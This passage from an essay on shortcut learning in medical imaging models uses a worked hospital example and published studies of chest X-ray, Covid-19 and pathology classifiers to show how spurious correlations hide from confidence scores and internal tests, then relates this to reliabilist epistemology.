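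Accuracy also declines gradually in experiments with real models. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests models that learn to classify sounds from one or five examples of each class and can use background noise as a shortcut. Accuracy was highest when backgrounds went with the same classes as in the examples, lower when the background no longer indicated the class, and lowest when test sounds tended to have backgrounds from the wrong class's examples.

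### A model that also uses the lungs

The mixed model from the example hospital uses the marker and a cloudy patch in the lung, and the patch has a ratio of 3.5. If the marker becomes uninformative and the patch's ratio does not change, the combined ratio for an image with both features falls from 31.5 to 3.5, or from 15 decibans to 5.4. The output for such an image is still evidence of sickness, but the model continues to display a probability of 89% when the true probability is now 47%.

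| | Patients | Displayed probability | Sick patients | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and patch | 150 | 89% | 70 | 47% |
| Marker only | 350 | 46% | 30 | 9% |
| Patch only | 150 | 9% | 70 | 47% |
| Neither | 350 | 1% | 30 | 9% |

The marker now makes no difference to the true probability of disease, but for patients with a patch it still raises the displayed probability from 9% to 89%. Added up over all 1,000 patients, the displayed probabilities imply about 310 cases, but there are only 200. The model also underestimates the risk for some patients. Of the 200 sick patients, 70 have a patch and no marker, and the model gives each of them only a 9% probability. A doctor who worried only about false alarms would miss these patients.

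A partial change in the correlation causes a smaller error. If the marker is uninformative for a quarter of the X-rays, its ratio is 4, the combined ratio is 14, and the true probability for an image with both features is 78%. The model displays a probability 11 points higher, a gap that could easily go unnoticed.

### Why the confidence score gives no warning

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so about 89% of the cases it gives 89% are positive. The mixed model was perfectly calibrated at the example hospital. It still gives 89% at the new hospital because it computes the number from the image alone, and the image is the same. The model learned the ratio of 9 for the marker during training, and a single X-ray doesn't show how often the marker accompanies the disease at the hospital where it was taken.

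Even a large batch of X-rays without diagnoses may not reveal that the correlation has changed. In the example hospital, 26% of images carry the marker. If a new hospital puts the marker on 26% of its images at random, the marker-only model still outputs "sick" for 260 patients in 1,000, so monitoring its outputs would show nothing unusual, even though only 52 of those patients are sick instead of 180.

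When the marker's frequency does change, the change is easy to misread. If the token is on half of all images, the marker-only model gets the same inputs as it would if the prevalence had risen to 50% and the token still tracked the disease. An automatic correction that assumed a prevalence shift would raise the displayed probability after "sick" from 69% to 90%, when the true probability is 20%. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that corrections for prevalence shift assume that nothing else has shifted, and may badly damage calibration if the cause is a change in the images. Their method sorts shifts into prevalence, covariate and mixed, with no separate category for a changed correlation.

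*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two problems in systems that answer only when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. When irrelevant requests rose to 30% of the total, accuracy on the answered requests fell to 75%. Reweighting the data to match the new proportions brought accuracy back to 94%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the right answers changed but the inputs did not, comparing old and new inputs gave no information for correcting the system. Only new labels helped, and with a change of 10% the recalibrated system abstained on every request.

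Image classifiers can be overconfident in the same way about unfamiliar subtypes. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained classifiers on broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data, such as new species from a familiar order. On most of their datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points, while average confidence fell by only 7 to 16. They then blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar images until accuracy had fallen by the same amount. Confidence fell by an average of 17 points on the corrupted images, but by only 10 on the new subtypes, where the images looked normal. Recalibrating the models on familiar subtypes narrowed the gap but did not close it. An X-ray with a misleading token also looks normal, so there is reason to expect the same weakness, although Su and colleagues did not test shortcuts.

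Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, provide more direct evidence. They used 1,444 trained models to test ten methods for predicting accuracy on new data without labels. Many of these methods use the models' confidence. For each of 29 datasets, they measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one. The ten methods averaged about 0.7 on corrupted versions of small photographs, but close to 0 on two datasets chosen for their strong spurious correlations. On a third, of chest X-rays, the average was −0.25, so the methods tended to rank worse models higher. When Yu and colleagues divided another dataset into groups without strong spurious correlations, the averages were between 0.64 and 0.79. They suggest that overconfidence explains the poor results. For example, models that have learned that blond people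 in photographs are usually women tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

Averages over all patients can hide the problem as well. A model's confidence here is the probability it gives to the more likely label. When the marker becomes uninformative, the marker-only model's average confidence falls from 90% to 83% while its accuracy falls to 50%, a gap that anyone with the diagnoses can see. The mixed model's average confidence falls from 91% to 81% and its accuracy from 91% to 79%, so it still looks well calibrated. This is because two errors nearly cancel in the average. The model is far too sure that patients with both features are sick, and not nearly sure enough that patients with only the marker are healthy.

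### Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution

A model's accuracy on an internal test, which uses data like its training data, may predict its accuracy on other data even if its confidence does not. Researchers who compared many models on standard benchmarks often found that models with higher internal accuracy were also more accurate on other data. They call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and some took it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

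The example shows when the pattern should hold. A model that used only the lung patch would be right for 78% of patients at either site, if the prevalence and the patch's frequencies did not change. The marker-only model is right for 90% at the example hospital, and its accuracy falls by 4 points for every tenth of the X-rays that come from the second site. It is at least as accurate as the lung model up to k = 0.3, so the internal test ranks the two correctly up to that point and incorrectly beyond it. The mixed model is still 79% accurate when the marker is completely uninformative, and it becomes less accurate than the lung model only after the marker's correlation with the disease reverses.

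Salaudeen, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, finds that a test can expose reliance on a non-causal correlation only if the correlation is reversed or its signal sufficiently weakened outside the training distribution. Benchmarks that reverse the correlation do not show strong accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for such a test and then audited the leading benchmarks. Most still showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that they don't contain the shifts that would reveal a shortcut. If so, their reassuring results about shortcuts come largely from how the benchmarks were built.

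In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found that reversing a shortcut also reversed which of two training methods scored better. They trained text classifiers on three datasets and created a shortcut in each dataset in three different ways. One way was to insert words that matched the label in 70% of one half of the training texts and 90% of the other half, but never in the final test. They compared ordinary training with a method that penalises reliance on features whose relation to the label varies between the two halves. In all nine set-ups, ordinary training scored 2 to 12 points higher within the training distribution and 7 to 58 points lower on the reversed data. The sizes of these gaps may not carry over to a hospital, because complete reversal is an extreme test and the researchers trained only the last layer of each network. But the results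 show that the model with the better score within the training distribution can be the one that relies more on the shortcut.

The same reversal can occur in part of an ordinary dataset without showing up in the overall result. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four collections, and the external test used 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of the external images with the lowest possible correlation. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher internal accuracy tended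 to do worse on those images.

A model can be less accurate than another on most patients and still be more accurate overall if its advantage on the rest is large enough. For example, a model that is one point less accurate on 77% of patients but ten points more accurate on the rest is about 1.5 points more accurate overall.

To guard against finding a negative correlation merely because they had searched for one, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation was still negative when the two groups had different kinds of architecture. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the chosen images were not simply the hardest. The search worked less well on some datasets. In one of photographs and drawings, the largest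 subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the total.

The subset was still found by a search, and a doctor couldn't easily pick out this group of patients. It differed from the full set in sex, race and how often the X-rays showed support devices such as tubes or certain conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs). These differences are clues to the shortcuts involved, and the negative correlation is consistent with a shortcut, but neither proves that a particular one is responsible.

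How informative the internal score is also depends on the kind of change. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), accuracy on the original kind of data was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images, but a weak and inconsistent predictor when the classes themselves changed. Success on one external test also may not predict success on another, so a model that has done well at a second hospital may still fail at a third. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) measured language models on several external test sets during training on a task, then removed the part of their performance that internal performance could predict. The remaining performance was positively correlated between some test sets and negatively between others, and the direction for the same two sets could differ between models.

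## What happened when diagnostic models were moved between hospitals

Diagnostic models often score lower on images from hospitals that supplied none of their training data. In a few studies, researchers traced much of the drop to a shortcut. In others the cause is less clear, because scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. A shortcut can also keep working at another hospital, so that the score doesn't fall.

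### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reported what they believed to be the first test of a radiology neural network across hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) clinical centre, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays were labelled with it, than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The Indiana patients were all outpatients.

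Zech and colleagues trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested each on new images. The AUCs were:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

External scores were significantly lower than internal scores in three of five comparisons. Each single-hospital model did worse on the other hospital's patients, and the model trained on both hospitals did worse in Indiana. The two single-hospital models did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but this is weak evidence that they work as well there, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had the pneumonia label. The NIH model scored 0.725 in Indiana, with a confidence interval from 0.644 to 0.807,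 so its true score there could be much lower than its internal score or slightly higher.

The model that scored 0.931 on the pool scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about as well as the models trained on one hospital. The pooled AUC can be higher because it also counts pairs in which the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, and a model can get those pairs right just by recognising the hospital. To see how high the AUC could get this way, Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, which gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pool.

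Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the two collections and 20% of those without pneumonia. If someone doesn't know where an X-ray was taken, learning that it came from Mount Sinai therefore multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 4.5. The odds don't change for a doctor at either hospital, who already knows where the X-ray was taken.

The model's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because it could no longer benefit from telling the two training hospitals apart, a benefit that doctors at Mount Sinai and the NIH never had. Its score in Indiana was still higher than its score at either training hospital taken separately. It was also higher than the Indiana scores of the models trained on a single hospital, so training on both hospitals may have helped there, although the confidence intervals overlap.

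How much a single output should count as evidence also varied between hospitals. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the model flagged about 95% of the pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. Their sensitivities and specificities imply that a flag had a likelihood ratio of 3.2 in the pool, but only 1.7 at Mount Sinai, 1.2 at the NIH and 1.3 in Indiana. A radiologist at the NIH who relied on the pooled result would have given each flag far too much weight, even though NIH data had helped to train the model. The internal test was sound for a patient drawn at random from the pool, but each hospital treats its own patients, who are not a random sample of the pool.

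The models' predicted probabilities were also very inaccurate. A calibration slope compares observed rates of disease with predicted ones, and is 1 for a well-calibrated model. It was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH patients and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai patients. Much of this error must come from the difference in prevalence, which would distort the probabilities of even a model with no shortcut.

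Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai, and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The network relied heavily on the metal tokens that mark left and right, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

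A second network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images later. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut even within one hospital. This shortcut would be weak, because the likelihood ratio for pneumonia is about 0.7 for an emergency department image and very close to 1 for a ward image.

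Both networks had to identify where each image was taken. Their success shows that the images contain this information, but not that the pneumonia models used it.

### Changing only the link between hospital and disease

Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts to test whether a model would use the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Overall, 5% of the patients in each cohort had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals varied, from 5% of patients at each to 9.9% at one and 0.1% at the other. They trained a model on each cohort in the same way, then tested it on new patients from that cohort and on the Indiana X-rays.

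| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The five cohorts vary in how well the hospital predicts the disease, while the two hospitals' differences in scanners, patients and labelling are present in all of them. The internal and Indiana scores are almost the same when the hospital does not predict the disease, but when it predicts the disease well, the internal score rises and a gap opens. So the other differences between these hospitals and Indiana were not enough to produce a measurable gap by themselves.

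In the first cohort in the table, Mount Sinai has 990 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia and 9,010 of the 19,000 without it. A classifier that recognised only the hospital and labelled every Mount Sinai patient "pneumonia" would have a sensitivity of 99% and a false alarm rate of 47% among patients without it. For a patient from the pooled cohort, its "pneumonia" output would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.47, or about 2.1. Its "no pneumonia" output would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 0.02. At either hospital alone, the classifier would give every patient the same output, so the ratio would be exactly 1.

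This classifier would have an AUC of 0.76. If a model ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the model from the balanced cohort did on its test (0.739), its AUC would be about 0.87. Recognising the hospital could therefore account for most of the rise from 0.739 to 0.899.

Either of two weaknesses in the experiment could have lowered the Indiana score without any shortcut. In the skewed cohorts, nearly all the pneumonia cases come from one hospital, so the model is trained on less varied examples of pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because the labelling program there counted a case as positive when the radiologist merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The Indiana scores are imprecise too: 0.641 (interval 0.552 to 0.730) and 0.732 (interval 0.645 to 0.819). The rise in the internal scores is much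 better established than the fall in Indiana. The rise shows that the models used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because a model that used only the appearance of the lungs would have gained little from the skew.

### Covid-19 and the edited X-rays

For many of the Covid-19 models published in 2020, researchers needed positive X-rays quickly, so they took them from one place and the negative ones from another. Source and disease were therefore perfectly correlated in the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to see what the models had learned.

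The first dataset was assembled in the usual way, with 408 positive X-rays that an online repository had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. A rule that recognised the source of each X-ray would make no mistakes on the internal test but would be useless at any single hospital. The second dataset looked safer because the same research team had published both its positives and its negatives, all from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

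Models trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. DeGrave and colleagues expected models trained on the Spanish images to transfer better, but these also scored high on images from their own dataset and low on outside images.

They then tested two explanations for the drop other than shortcuts. The network might have been too complex, but two simpler models had the same gap. Or "positive" might have meant different things in the two datasets. Pictures in publications tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. So they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 on it, but the gap remained.

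The researchers looked for the shortcuts by drawing saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image or the position of the shoulders. The researchers also trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a doctor would expect, but they also had different markers and borders. The Covid-19 models reliably classified the redrawn negatives as positive and the redrawn positives as negative.

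DeGrave and colleagues got the most direct evidence by editing images by hand. They swapped the markers on one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of Covid-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they usually were in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

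These figures come from single images, so they don't give an average effect. But the edits changed the markers and left the lungs as they were. At least for these images, that rules out sicker patients, different labels, and other explanations that complicate most external tests.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a test of Covid-19 image collections that uses networks able to respond only to an image's sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, the first open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This rules out those two shortcuts in the three collections, though they could still contain others.

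### Large pretrained models

Since then, developers have moved towards foundation models, large networks trained once on a huge, varied dataset and then adapted to many tasks. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which a small classifier learns to diagnose. One might hope that training on images from enough hospitals would stop the peculiarities of each from affecting the diagnosis.

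Differences between hospitals still matter in pathology. Laboratories stain and scan tissue slightly differently, which gives each centre's slides a recognisable look. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten public models on 2,000 small patches of tissue slides, covering five types of cancer from five medical centres. A simple classifier using the models' embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. For every model, it was less accurate at identifying the type of cancer, reaching at most 83%.

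They also looked at which patches the models treat as similar. For each patch, they took the 50 nearest others in the embedding and counted how many showed the same cancer and how many came from the same centre. They defined the robustness index as the first total divided by the second. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at about 1.2. Phikon-v2 had 0.74, lower than its predecessor's 0.84.

A model can record the centre without harm if the classifier built on it ignores that part of the embedding, but De Jong and colleagues found that the centre affected diagnoses too. They examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, using breast and colon cancer slides from all five centres. If centres made no difference, then when the classifier mistook one cancer for the other, about a fifth of the neighbours with the wrong label would have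 come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. Logistic regression, which can learn to ignore parts of the embedding, also made more mistakes on the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the centre.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), which is some evidence that variety helps. But performance still dropped across centres even after the researchers had standardised the stains and corrected the embeddings. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning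 has since brought a range of models to about 0.9 on this benchmark.

For chest X-rays, the evidence is more about what models encode than what they use. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measured how much 18 models agree in representing each of 2,500 X-rays. The collection that an X-ray came from explained 48% of the variation in agreement, and the 14 medical findings explained 10%. These shares overlap because the collections differ in their patients. With the other variables taken into account, the collection still explained 14% and the findings less than 1%. So the source strongly affects how these models represent an image, but a diagnosis based on that representation might not depend on the source.

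In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) could tell from a model's embeddings which part of a dataset's file structure an X-ray belonged to. The dataset doesn't record hospitals, so they don't call this hospital recognition. When they altered the model to remove this information, it also became worse at its medical task, and the alteration that removed the most information reduced its performance the most.

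Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for shortcuts inside MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and doctors' reports on them. They attached 17 simple classifiers to successive layers of its image network and recorded how confident each was. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that a faint pattern spread over the whole image, such as noise, makes the classifiers on early layers more confident, while a small object does this for those on late layers.

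One of Pedersen and colleagues' tests used PadChest, a collection from a single Spanish hospital with scanners from two manufacturers. Philips scanners took 219 of the 248 training images that showed a collapsed lung, but only half of the images that didn't, so the scanner alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Confidence rose in the early layers, as it would if the model were using scanner noise. There was no such rise for an enlarged heart, where the two scanners were about equally common among the sick and the healthy. This fits the idea that models learn to use scanner differences only when they help predict the diagnosis. But the test data had only four collapsed lungs from the other scanner, whose images also carry a letter "R" that could itself serve as a shortcut. They draw no firm conclusion about which feature was responsible, and they did not test whether MedCLIP recognises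 hospitals.

### Other reasons for a lower score elsewhere

At the example hospital, the model that uses only the lung patch has an AUC of 0.75. If it moves to a hospital that sees patients earlier in the disease, where 50% of the sick have a patch instead of 70%, its AUC falls to 0.65 and its likelihood ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.5. The marker-only model's AUC would fall by the same 0.10 if its correlation broke for a quarter of the patients. Someone who saw only each model's AUC before and after the change couldn't tell which model had the shortcut.

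Wrong labels can lower a model's measured AUC nearly as much. Suppose the second hospital has the same patients as the first, but its records wrongly list 10% of the sick as healthy and 10% of the healthy as sick. Measured against those records, the lung model's AUC is 0.67, even though its outputs are as good as before.

Labels in the large public chest X-ray collections contain errors because programs extract most of the labels from radiologists' reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that a program labelled as pneumonia although the radiologist found nothing "to suggest pneumonia". Two radiologists who checked a sample of the labels often disagreed with them. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, had already argued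 that chest X-ray models have trouble when moved because of a shift in the labels, not in the images.

Rafferty and Rajan's own results are hard to explain by labelling rules alone. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four collections and tested them on all four, using six labels, such as pneumonia and "no finding". On the collections they were trained on, the networks had average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.94. Those trained on MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, averaged 0.86 there but 0.52 on CheXpert, from Stanford, barely better than chance, even though the same program labelled both collections. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a classifier that could identify an image's collection almost perfectly, so the images contained information that the networks could have used as a shortcut.

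Still, differences between hospitals can't explain some of the variation in these scores. Two networks trained on the same CheXpert images and tested on the same PadChest images scored 0.880 and 0.543. The first scored well above its internal result of 0.816. Rafferty and Rajan used only one random seed, and their version of PadChest had only 48 cases of collapsed lung, which would leave about five for the test set. A few images could therefore change the average substantially.

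Rafferty and Rajan's networks averaged 0.51 when they were moved from the NIH's images to CheXpert, but Bouaziz and colleagues, who also trained on NIH labels and tested on CheXpert, got AUCs between 0.82 and 0.88. The two teams prepared the images and matched the labels differently, and they started from differently pretrained networks. Whatever the exact cause, moving between those two hospitals does not by itself explain the fall to chance.

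Different equipment may also cause a model to fail at a new hospital. If the new scanner produces blurrier images or different contrast, a model that relies on real signs of disease may miss them. This is a fault in the model, but it isn't a shortcut, and adjusting the images may be enough to fix it.

Why a model does worse at a new hospital matters to a doctor interpreting its output. If the lung model does worse because the disease is milder, its outputs still depend on the patient's lungs, so they are still evidence even for someone who knows which ward the patient is on. If the marker model does worse, its outputs may be no evidence at all. An external score can't show which of these has happened. The engineered cohorts and the edited X-rays are more informative because the researchers changed the suspected shortcut, or its link to the disease, and little else.

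### Shortcuts that hospitals share

An external test can also miss a shortcut. If a second hospital uses the token the same way as the example hospital, the marker-only model scores equally well there and would seem to have learned something general about the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues think that some of the Covid-19 models' shortcuts still worked at new hospitals. They found that networks can tell a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or from back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If more men than women test positive in both places, recognising men can improve a model's predictions in both. The difference in how patients were positioned was also present in both of their datasets. The models lost half of their performance in the move, and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts like these, so they conclude that only a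 minority of the original performance came from signs of the disease.

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites other researchers' finding that models can classify chest X-rays well with the lungs masked out. Some of the information outside the lungs is specific to one hospital, but some, such as a patient's build or intensive care tubes and wires, means much the same everywhere.

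Shared shortcuts often come from medical practice, because doctors in different hospitals treat the same disease in similar ways. Zech and colleagues note that a model that relies on chest drains could pass tests at many hospitals, then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. They suggest that a pneumonia model might likewise learn that patients who get portable X-rays are usually sicker. This would be true at most hospitals, but of little use to a doctor who had ordered the X-ray.

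Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network, trained on the NIH's images, that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without. For MedCLIP they found a much smaller difference, 0.840 against 0.812. This is not reliable evidence that MedCLIP relies less on drains, because a program had decided which of the healthy patients' X-rays contained them. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye, they found drains in three that the program had marked as having none.

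An external test could hide the gap between the earlier network's two scores. On another hospital's archive with a similar share of patients already treated, the network might well have the same overall AUC as on the first. In an emergency department, where most patients with a collapsed lung have no drain yet, its score would probably be nearer to 0.77, even if the department were in the hospital that supplied the training data.

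## Local and global reliability in epistemology

The marker-only model is correct for 900 of 1,000 patients at the example hospital, but for only about 500 of 1,000 where the token is on half of all X-rays regardless of disease. Process reliabilists hold that a belief's justification depends on the share of true beliefs produced by the process behind it, so they have to decide which patients to count. Philosophers have mostly argued about this choice using invented cases. In one of the best known, a woman recognises barns by a shortcut.

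### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

In 1986, Goldman gave an account of knowledge that combined local and global reliability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, local reliability is success at getting the truth in scenarios linked to the one at hand, and global reliability is how reliable a type of process is across all or many of its uses.

Suppose the model outputs "sick" for a patient on the chest ward who has the disease. Whether the doctor's belief is locally reliable in Goldman's sense depends on close alternatives, such as what the doctor would have believed if this patient had been healthy. If the patient would then have gone to another ward, there would have been no marker, and the doctor would not have made a mistake. If the patient would have come to the chest ward anyway with some other complaint, the marker would still have been there, and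 the doctor would have wrongly believed that the patient was sick. Two patients with the same output can differ in this way, and the model's 90% accuracy over the whole hospital doesn't determine which case applies to either of them.

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, draw a different contrast. For them, local reliability is success in the believer's actual surroundings, such as one district or one hospital. Their contrast is the relevant one for shortcut-dependent models, because a correlation shift changes the surroundings and alters the share of right answers across a whole population of patients. Goldman's local reliability concerns one belief at a time and matters mainly to whether that belief is knowledge.

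Goldman's global reliability is also an awkward measure for a model, because it depends on where people use the model. If only the example hospital buys the marker-only model, 90% of its outputs are right. If nine other hospitals also buy it, each with the token on a random half of its images, and all ten use it equally often, the share falls to 54%. Nothing has changed at the example hospital, and it would be odd if a doctor's belief there stopped being justified because other hospitals bought the model.

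A reliabilist can avoid this by counting hypothetical uses as well as real ones, but then has to say which hypothetical uses matter. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, mentions counting either those in situations close to the believer's own or those in conditions that are normal for the process. Henderson and Horgan count uses across a much wider range of situations.

### Athena and Fortuna

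Henderson and Horgan argue for that range with a pair of cases. In one region, most apparent barns are facades. All the yellow ones are real barns, and none of the others are. Athena has seen many barns elsewhere and recognises them in the ordinary way, so in this region she often mistakes a facade for a barn. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes that every yellow building she sees is a barn, which in this region is right each time.

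Suppose the region has 20 barns and 80 facades. Athena believes that all 100 are barns and is right about 20. Fortuna believes that only the 20 yellow buildings are barns, and she is right about all of them. If justification depended only on local success, Fortuna would be justified and Athena would not. Henderson and Horgan judge the opposite, and many readers will probably agree with them. Athena is doing what any competent person would do, while Fortuna has jumped to a conclusion from a single building.

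Henderson and Horgan's explanation starts from how people acquire good ways of forming beliefs. On the reconstruction in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023), we ultimately want justification to provide the reliability that comes from refining a process in light of its successes and failures. Athena has refined her way of recognising barns like this, but Fortuna has not. Henderson and Horgan argue that processes refined in this way will be reliable across a wide range of possible environments compatible with the believer's experience. They call this transglobal reliability and require it for justification. Fortuna's process lacks it, while Athena's has it even though it works badly where she is now.

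Henderson and Horgan look beyond the actual world even though it contains plenty of ordinary barns on which Athena would do well. One reason is the new evil demon problem, a much-discussed objection to reliabilism. In Beddor's version, a demon causes all the perceptual experiences of Renée and everyone else in her world. She seems to see a tree and believes that there is one, but there are no trees. Perception is unreliable everywhere in her world, yet most people's intuition is that she is justified. A theory that counted all actual uses of perception in her world would imply that she isn't. On Henderson and Horgan's theory, she can be justified, because her way of forming beliefs would succeed in many other worlds that she couldn't tell apart from her own.

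Henderson and Horgan (2013), in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, expect a process to be globally reliable, and commonly locally reliable too, only in environments that are hospitable to it. They also require it to be under "suitable modulational control", meaning that it responds to information about risks. In training, a perceiver's competence becomes automatically sensitive to signs of the risks it has met, which makes it more reliable. If Athena walked round one of the buildings and found only timber props behind it, we would expect her to look more carefully at the next one.

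### Fortuna's rule as a shortcut

Fortuna's rule is like a shortcut. It uses a building's colour to predict whether it is a barn, relying on a correlation that holds in one region but may not hold in the next. Within the region, this correlation is stronger than the marker's. The marker's likelihood ratio is 9, while a yellow wall's is infinite because no facade there is yellow. In a region where people painted barns and facades yellow equally often, the ratio would be 1. Testing the rule on more buildings from the same region would not reveal the problem, for the same reason that an internal test doesn't reveal a model's shortcut.

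Athena also has a counterpart in the model that uses only the cloudy patch in the lung, if that model moves to a specialist clinic. At the clinic, as at the example hospital, 20% of patients have the disease and 70% of those have a patch. But the clinic's other patients have other lung conditions, and 70% of them also have a patch. The patch therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 at the clinic, and only 20% of the model's "sick" outputs are correct, which is no better than the prevalence. If the clinic happens to use the token just as the example hospital does, 69% of the marker-only model's "sick" outputs are correct. Out of 1,000 patients, the marker-only model classifies 900 correctly and the patch model 380.

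If the two models are exactly analogous to the two women, a doctor at the clinic is justified in believing the patch model, and a colleague is not justified in believing the marker-only model. This is harder to accept than the verdict about the barns, at least for anyone who has to treat the patients. Some of the original intuition may be about the people. Athena has been careful, and nobody would blame her for being fooled by facades she had no reason to expect. But as Buijsman points out, a person can be blameless and still lack the kind of justification that reliabilists have in mind. Buijsman, who proposes measuring reliability over inputs similar to the one at hand, would deny that Athena is justified if the region were large and varied enough.

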